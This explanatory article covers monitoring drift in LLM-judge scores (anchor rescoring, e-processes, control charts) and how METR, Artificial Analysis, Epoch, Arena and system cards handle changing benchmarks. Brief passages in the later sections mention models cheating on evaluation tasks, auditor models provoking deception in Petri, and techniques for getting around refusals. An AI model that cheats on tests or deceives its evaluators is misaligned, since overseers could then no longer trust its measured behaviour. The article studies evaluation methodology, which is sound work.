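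A single author simulated all of these streams by drawing from saved scores. In the simulations, an unchanged judge always gave an anchor the same score, whereas real judges' scores vary from one request to the next. This noise would also affect the starting average. If a judge's score for one answer varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, scoring 200 anchors once gives an average that is typically off by about 0.007. A monitor that runs for long enough could eventually mistake that small error for a change. A team can reduce the error by scoring every anchor several times at the start.

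The team should also do this after choosing the anchors. Donoghue and Sgammato showed that choosing answers by their original marks can create the appearance of drift, and the same would happen if a team picked anchors that the judge happened to score highly.

### How many anchors, and how often?

With too few anchor scores, the method tends to give the wrong verdict rather than no verdict. Li reduced the set from 200 anchors to 50, rescored one after every 20 items instead of every five, and made the judge harsher by 0.25. With a guard window of 50 items, 48 of 60 judge changes on HelpSteer2 led to the wrong verdict, "system", compared with none before. On the summaries, 58 of 60 did, compared with five before.

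The live scores fell as soon as the judge changed, and the main monitor raised its alarm before the anchor monitor had enough evidence. On HelpSteer2, the anchor monitor needed a median of 120 items to detect the change with frequent rescoring and 420 with infrequent rescoring. These correspond to 24 and 21 anchor scores, so detection took about the same amount of evidence in both cases, but anchor scores arrived a quarter as often with infrequent rescoring. This suggests that the rate of rescoring matters more here than the number of different anchors. A larger set is still useful because it covers more kinds of answers.

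A more sensitive main monitor makes the problem worse. In a smaller test with the stricter prompt, Li kept the anchors the same but had the strong judge score 30% of live answers instead of 10%. Wrong "system" verdicts rose from 7% to 33%. A team that monitors its product more closely therefore has to rescore anchors more often or wait longer before reaching a verdict.

Li's main configuration costs about 0.64 times as much as having the strong judge score every live answer. The cheap judge accounts for 0.125, the strong judge's sample for 0.30 and the anchors for 0.20. With the 300-item window that produced the 110 correct attributions, the cost rises to between 0.68 and 0.71. At Li's prices, having the strong judge score 10,000 answers a day costs $15.60, so the saving is about $5 a day. A version that costs 0.21 times as much as full judging misses most declines in the product.

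A busy product may not need to score an anchor after every fifth answer. At 10,000 answers a day, that would mean 2,000 anchor scores, or ten for each of the 200 anchors. The team could instead rescore all 200 once a day and whenever the main monitor raises an alarm, at a cost of about $0.31 each time. If the differences between the old and new scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, their average over 200 anchors has a standard error of 0.014, which is small enough to detect most of the shifts in Li's study. Li did not test this design. It would avoid relying on which of two alarms goes off first, but the team could notice a more lenient judge up to a day late.

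Anchor sets recommended for occasional checks are similar in size. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends 100 items by default and at least 30 to 50 for simple labels, including borderline cases, and advises rerunning them when the model version changes. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) also advises rechecking a judge after a provider's update. Teams can follow this advice only if they know about the update. Regular rescoring also covers updates that providers don't announce.

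### Changes that the verdict can miss

The main monitor never raises an alarm when scores rise, so it can't expose a false improvement. It can also miss a real decline if the judge has become more lenient. The new judge version raised helpfulness scores by 0.064, and the monitor allows a fall of 0.05, so helpfulness could drop by 0.11 without counting as a decline. The anchor monitor tests for both rises and falls, and would usually detect the judge change eventually.

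Sunkavalli found that successive updates from the same provider can move severity in opposite directions, so teams have good reason to test for rises in the live scores too. This would double the number of e-processes and raise the main monitor's threshold from 300 to 600. Because e-processes grow by multiplication, reaching the higher threshold would require only about 12% more evidence.

The anchor monitor tracks averages, so it could miss a judge that starts giving nearly everything the same score, as one Mistral version did. If that score equaled the judge's old average, the average gap between its scores and the human labels would not change. A team should also run Zhang and Yang's check for lost resolution on the anchor scores.

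Averages can also hide a change in one topic. If a judge becomes 0.2 points harsher on computer code and a tenth of the anchors contain code, the overall average falls by only 0.02. Separate anchor monitors for each topic would show the change more clearly, but each would receive fewer scores and need a higher threshold.

A "system" verdict means only that live scores fell and the judge's scores on the anchors did not. Users may have started to ask harder questions. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other possible causes, including changes to the tools or documents the model uses and to its refusal rules. An unchanged judge may also misjudge the product's new answers, as Omni-Judge did when it rejected correct answers in an unfamiliar form. Engineers should read some of the low-scoring answers before they withdraw a version.

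This last problem grows as the anchors age and current answers resemble them less. The human labels may also reflect an outdated standard. Li recommends refreshing the anchors periodically. If the team scores the old and new sets together while the judge is stable, it can start the new baseline without a gap in monitoring.

### Control charts and other change detectors

Manufacturers have watched for gradual changes in their output for about a century, mostly with control charts. A Shewhart chart plots each new measurement against limits, often set three standard deviations above and below the average of a reference period. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, about one in 370 falls outside the limits by chance. The chart detects large, sudden changes well, but after a lasting shift of one standard deviation, it takes about 44 measurements on average before one falls outside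 the limits.

A CUSUM chart accumulates small deviations instead. In the betting example, it corresponds to a gambler who may start again with 1 unit whenever the money falls below that amount:

new total = result of the latest bet × the larger of 1 and the old total

A long quiet period therefore leaves the gambler with no losses to recover. But a gambler who can always start again will eventually reach any threshold, even when nothing has changed, so the chart can make false alarms rare but can't eliminate them. Statisticians measure its reliability by the average number of observations before a false alarm.

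*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) extends this approach to data that don't follow a known distribution. With its method, a threshold of 1,000 guarantees an average of at least 1,000 observations before a false alarm. A team with 2,000 anchor scores a day could therefore get two false alarms a day. To guarantee an average of at least 100 days before a false alarm, it would need a threshold of 200,000. In the betting example, this would lengthen the typical wait to detect a real change from about 66 answers to 117.

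Li's method gives a stronger guarantee, because it limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Shin and colleagues point out that under such a guarantee, detection typically becomes slower the later the change comes. Li also sizes each bet by the average of past gaps, so a year without changes would probably dilute the first signs of a change. Every change in the experiments came early, at item 300, so the typical delays may not hold for a monitor that has run for months.

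In Li's comparison on the same anchor scores, the e-process did better than Page–Hinkley, a detector related to CUSUM. The percentages are for HelpSteer2 and TL;DR respectively:

| Detector | False alarms without a change | New version detected | Stricter prompt detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% |
| E-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% |

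Li set the Page–Hinkley threshold using 60 streams without changes, and a new product might not have such streams. The comparison does not include a standard CUSUM chart or Shin and colleagues' method, so it does not show that the e-process is the best choice for a monitor that runs indefinitely.

Educational testing faced this problem before AI evaluation did. *The Use of Quality Control and Data Mining Techniques* (von Davier, 2012) reviews Shewhart and CUSUM charts for exams that are given almost continuously, where small errors in the scale can build up quickly. *Monitoring of Scoring Using the e-rater Automated Scoring System and Human Raters* (Wang and von Davier, 2014) proposes ways to monitor human and automated essay scoring together.

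Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, found that a control chart with a fixed baseline raises alarms about legitimate changes, while one whose baseline moves with recent data absorbs slow drift. This dilemma applies to live product scores because a product is supposed to change. Anchors largely avoid it because product changes should not alter their scores, so a fixed baseline is right for them.

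### Testing the judge's interface directly

A team can also look for changes in the judge without asking it to score anything. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to models every hour and asked for one token, a word or piece of a word, in reply. Some vendors also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, but a lasting shift in their averages suggests the model or the system around it has changed. Hourly tests would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

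The researchers tracked 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Open-weight models, which users might expect to be especially stable, accounted for 34 of them. The researchers found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but they had only 6.9 endpoint-years of tracking there, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.4 per endpoint per year. No provider confirmed any of the changes.

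These tests show that something changed, but not whether the judge's scores changed. They can't detect an edit to the team's own judge prompt, and only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities the tests need. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) does without these probabilities by using prompts with two or more almost equally likely replies, so even a tiny change in the model alters how often each reply appears. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) notes that such prompts may have to be found again after each change, and instead uses one fixed set for all models. An hourly test of this kind would work well as a trigger for rescoring the full anchor set.

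Other recent monitors start from the live data. *WATCH* (2025) tries to distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in the labels that the same inputs receive. If the inputs are the product's answers and the labels are the judge's scores, a worse product should show up as a change in the answers, and a changed judge as a change in the scores that the same answers receive. The two would be hardest to tell apart when a new product version writes answers unlike any before, because there are no earlier scores for similar answers.

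*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines automatic labels with a small, continuing supply of true ones. If people provide the true labels, a change in the judge should not cause a false alarm about the system, because the human labels correct for it. Unlike Li's anchors, this method gives direct evidence about the quality of current answers, but people have to keep labelling for as long as the monitor runs. A team could reduce this labelling by using anchors for routine monitoring and asking people to label current answers only after a "system" verdict.

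## What do published records of AI progress do when their instruments change?

The best-known charts of AI progress run for years, so their publishers have the same problem as a company with a long-running dashboard. They cannot keep their instruments (the tests and the evaluator together) fixed, because the tests become too easy for newer models and vendors retire the judge models. How much a reader can learn from such a chart depends on whether the publisher reran the older models after each change.

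### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, expresses a model's ability as a length of time. It measures or estimates how long skilled people need for each of its tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that the model succeeds half the time. METR fits a curve for each model:

chance of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

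Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revision of both the tasks and the software that runs them. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and edited 53, which took the total from 170 to 228 and left about 102 in their original form. It reran 14 of the 33 models. Most of the others were no longer available, would have needed major changes to the software around them, or had never been near the frontier. These are some of the horizons, in minutes:

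| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the old scale and 59 times on the new one, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old scale and 131 on the new one. That is 21% shorter, which means 26% more doublings a year, though METR calls it 20% faster progress. Horizons grow 4.6-fold a year on the old estimate and 6.9-fold on the new one.

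The new doubling time lies within the old confidence interval, but METR points out that this is weak reassurance because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas these two sets overlap heavily. METR thinks the measured trend differs slightly because the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but some of that agreement is automatic because METR used the old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in both calculations.

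In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) gives a likely reason why the GPT-4 figures moved so much. On METR's 228 tasks, difficulty for AI barely increases as human completion time goes from 2 to 30 minutes, then rises steadily. A small change in a weak model's success rate therefore changes its horizon a lot. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is also much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

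METR checked how much of the revision came from the new software by running three models in all four combinations, which gives a full crossed comparison (in minutes):

| | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

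The new tasks raised o3's horizon by 22 minutes with the old software and by 41 minutes with the new software. Some of that difference is noise between runs, but METR found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software on the old tasks. The software hardly mattered on the new tasks. METR's conclusion that the tasks caused most of the revision is therefore well supported, at least for these models.

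### A revision without new runs

In March 2026 METR changed its figures again, this time without running any new tests. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fit had mistakenly included a penalty that flattened every curve. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its 50% point lies near the longest ones, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

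Other choices matter as much for models near the top of the scale. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because of its high scores on a handful of research tasks. METR also altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The fitted curve no longer had to account for careless failures on easy tasks, so it could fall more steeply. A new model that improved only by avoiding such failures could therefore look worse than its predecessor.

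The human reference times are also weakest for the longest tasks. METR had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, collecting human times for 50 new 32-hour tasks, with two attempts at each, would take over 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. In May METR added a warning to its chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." In November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on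 Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Such tasks cover work that automatic checks miss, but they make the record depend on human raters, whose standards can drift.

Readers easily lose track of which version a figure belongs to. The same article puts the doubling time in METR's original plot at four months, although METR's headline figure was seven. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about version 1.1, says the most relevant news is that the estimates of progress had "gotten a lot faster". The estimates were faster because METR had remeasured models from 2023 to 2025, not because AI had sped up since the previous version.

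### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. An unchanged model's score on the index has moved by more than the gaps between leading models. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reports that the top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 appeared in January 2026. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* describes the drop as deliberate, to leave room for future improvement.

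Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9 on 9 June. A week later, Artificial Analysis switched to version 4.1 and gave it 60. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* has figures for two of its rivals on that version, and Artificial Analysis published scores for all three on 1 September and again with version 4.3 later that month:

| Index version | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
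|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 64.9 | | |
| 4.1 | 60 | 61 | 59 |
| 4.1.1 | 62 | 63 | 61 |
| 4.3 | 50 | 51 | 47 |

Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 on version 4.1.1 and 53 on version 4.3. It scored 3 or 4 points higher than Fable 5 on each version used to test both, but comparing Fable 5's launch score with Fable 5.1's score on version 4.3 would show a 12-point drop. Some of the 3- or 4-point gain may not be Fable 5.1's own, because Anthropic sends flagged prompts to another model and Artificial Analysis counts that model's answers. For Fable 5.1, the other model could be Opus 5 instead of the weaker Opus 4.8.

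Most of these shifts come from new tests. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows that none of the ten tests in January's version 4.0 was still in the index in its original form by November. The August update to version 4.1.1 mainly replaced judges instead. GPT-5.6 Luna replaced GPT-4o, a Qwen model and Gemini 3 Flash as the judge on three tests, and the update also corrected the grader and updated the tasks on one other test. Artificial Analysis applied the change to all published scores and reported that most models moved by less than a point.

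The leaders rose by more than that. Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each gained 2 points in the rounded figures, which means between 1 and 3 points before rounding. Artificial Analysis attributes the general rise to more robust grading. If the old judges had been rejecting correct answers, as Omni-Judge did, the strongest models may have had the most to gain. A change of judge that barely affects most models' scores can shift the leaders' scores by as much as the gap between first and third place.

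Not every change of judge brings a new version number. During version 4.0, Artificial Analysis replaced the judges of two tests because Google had withdrawn the old ones, and by August one of those tests had its third judge of the year. Another test, AA-Briefcase, ranks models by comparing their work in pairs. Artificial Analysis freezes a model's rating when the model joins the index, so that later arrivals do not change its total. A difference of 100 rating points is worth 0.75 index points. In September, Artificial Analysis replaced all the judges for these comparisons, so the totals may combine verdicts from different panels unless it refreezes every rating. Raschka notes in *AA Intelligence Index* that the published ratings can also keep changing while the official total uses the frozen ones.

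Artificial Analysis says it held back updates to its index for months to keep it stable through a run of major launches, then brought some forward because models were improving so quickly.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, using models tested on more than one benchmark to link the benchmarks. Epoch AI therefore doesn't have to rerun every old model on every new test.

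Epoch sets the scale of its index by fixing the scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Any change in the measured distance between these two shifts the other models' scores. Suppose the calculation puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1, GPT-5 at 2 and a newer model at 3, which becomes 170 on the published scale. If adding a benchmark then moves GPT-5 to 2.25 and leaves the other two unchanged, the newer model's score falls to 162, although nobody has retested it. A reader calculating a growth rate should therefore take all the scores from one edition of the index.

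A model is a poor link between two benchmarks if it gets nearly everything right on the old one and nearly everything wrong on the new one. The linked index also covers only what its benchmarks test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but not on a fourth. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

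### Arena's leaderboard

Chen and colleagues found that Arena's voters became harder to satisfy. This need not affect Arena's ranking, which is based on which answers voters prefer. But Arena has changed how it calculates the ranking. It began in 2023 with Elo ratings, which depend on the order of the votes, and switched that December to Bradley–Terry ratings, which use all the votes at once. In 2024 it introduced style control, which estimates how much voters reward length and formatting and removes that effect from the ratings. With style control applied, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Style control became the default in 2025.

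Arena could recalculate every rating after these changes, including those of models it had withdrawn, because it had kept the votes and the features of the answers. But recalculating can't supply votes that Arena never collected, or show how a withdrawn model would do on today's prompts.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, criticized how models enter and leave Arena's ranking. Some developers had tested many private versions and published only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The paper also counted 205 public models that Arena had quietly stopped showing to voters, though it had listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a rating based on old prompts and opponents, which makes comparisons over time less reliable if people's questions change.

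Arena replied that it allowed any developer to test several versions, that choosing the one people like best is legitimate, and that votes cast after release determine a model's public score. It also disputed some of the paper's figures and simulations.

Fresh votes remove the luck involved in picking the highest-rated of several versions. If 27 equally good versions have ratings with a random error of 10 points, the highest-rated one will look about 20 points too strong on average, and later votes will erase that lead. With two versions, the expected excess is only about 6 points. If developers test more versions each year, early ratings will rise even when the models do not improve. Fresh votes do not remove the advantage from tailoring a model to Arena's voters, because that advantage is real on Arena, though it may not exist elsewhere. Fresh votes also help only if people vote on the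 model that the developer releases. An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, while the version that Meta released ranked 32nd when Arena added it.

### Safety scores in system cards

OpenAI warns in its GPT-6 Astra card that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable, so readers can't chart safety the simplest way, by copying one refusal rate from each card. A valid comparison needs the older model's score in the new card, produced with the new policy, grader and prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card similarly gives older models' health advice scores under both of its scoring rules.

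When only the grader has changed, developers can compare old and new models by rescoring saved answers. Tests of misbehaviour often need more, because another AI helps create the situation. In Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic released in 2025, an auditor model plays the users and tools around the model under test, and a judge model then scores the transcript. If a new auditor is better at provoking deception, a more honest model can receive a worse score. Rescoring old transcripts with the current judge would not reveal this, because those transcripts contain only what the old auditor provoked. The developer would also have to run the old model with the new auditor.

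Evaluations of dangerous capabilities have similar gaps. METR used three different instruments in about six months to assess Anthropic's strongest models. It published a time horizon for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that was at the limit of what its tasks could measure. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest tasks. The model generally did better than an early Mythos Preview, but the tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on its abilities. In November, METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks".

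That last judgment rested mainly on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic. It concerned an early snapshot of the model, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. The judgment is a reasonable comparison of two neighbouring models, but readers cannot add the "steps" together to measure how far Anthropic's models advanced between May and November.

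On 1 December Artificial Analysis announced a Safety Index, which measures how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. Because one publisher tests many developers' models in the same way, the index avoids the differences in testing between system cards. But part of the index checks whether refusals survive common techniques for getting around them. If developers train their models against those techniques, scores could rise while newer attacks still work.

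### Freeze, rerun, link or start again

The publishers have combined four practices, each with its own weakness:

| Practice | Protects against | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the tests and the judge | A change of standard | Known errors stay in place, models outgrow the tests, and a hosted judge may disappear |
| Rerun every model | Mixing old and new instruments | Computing and staff time, and retired models drop out |
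| Link through overlap | Losing the history when tests change | The result depends on which models or questions connect the tests |
| Start a new series | False comparisons with old scores | No trend until new results accumulate |

Rerunning models gives the clearest comparison, but it is slow and expensive. METR makes six attempts at each task and says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because people check whether the model cheated and may rescore the run. These reviewers also have to apply the same standard for cheating each time. A publisher can save money by rerunning only a few models, but those models should span the whole range of ability. METR's revision lowered its estimates for the weakest models and raised them for the strongest, so a correction based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 alone would have shown almost no change.

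A publisher that starts a new series can keep the old one visible, as METR's page does by still offering version 1.0 as a separate chart. If a few models have scores in both versions, readers can see how large the break is, even if the publisher doesn't convert the other scores.

A publisher can rescore the work it has saved without any promise from a vendor. METR corrected its curves using only stored pass-or-fail results. Stored programs are enough to apply a longer time limit, as Artificial Analysis did after finding that one test had failed correct but slow code. A judge can also compare a retired model's saved work with a new model's work on the same task, which keeps the old model in the competition. This requires the complete outputs, including any files the model produced, and a record of the prompt, the settings and the software around the model.

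Evaluators cannot tell from stored outputs how an old model would answer a new question, respond to a new auditor or perform with better tools. They have to run the model while it is still available. METR ran GPT-4-32k and o1-preview on its new tasks before the models were withdrawn, but only on the old software. Its tests of other models on both the old and new software indicate how much the change in software is likely to matter.
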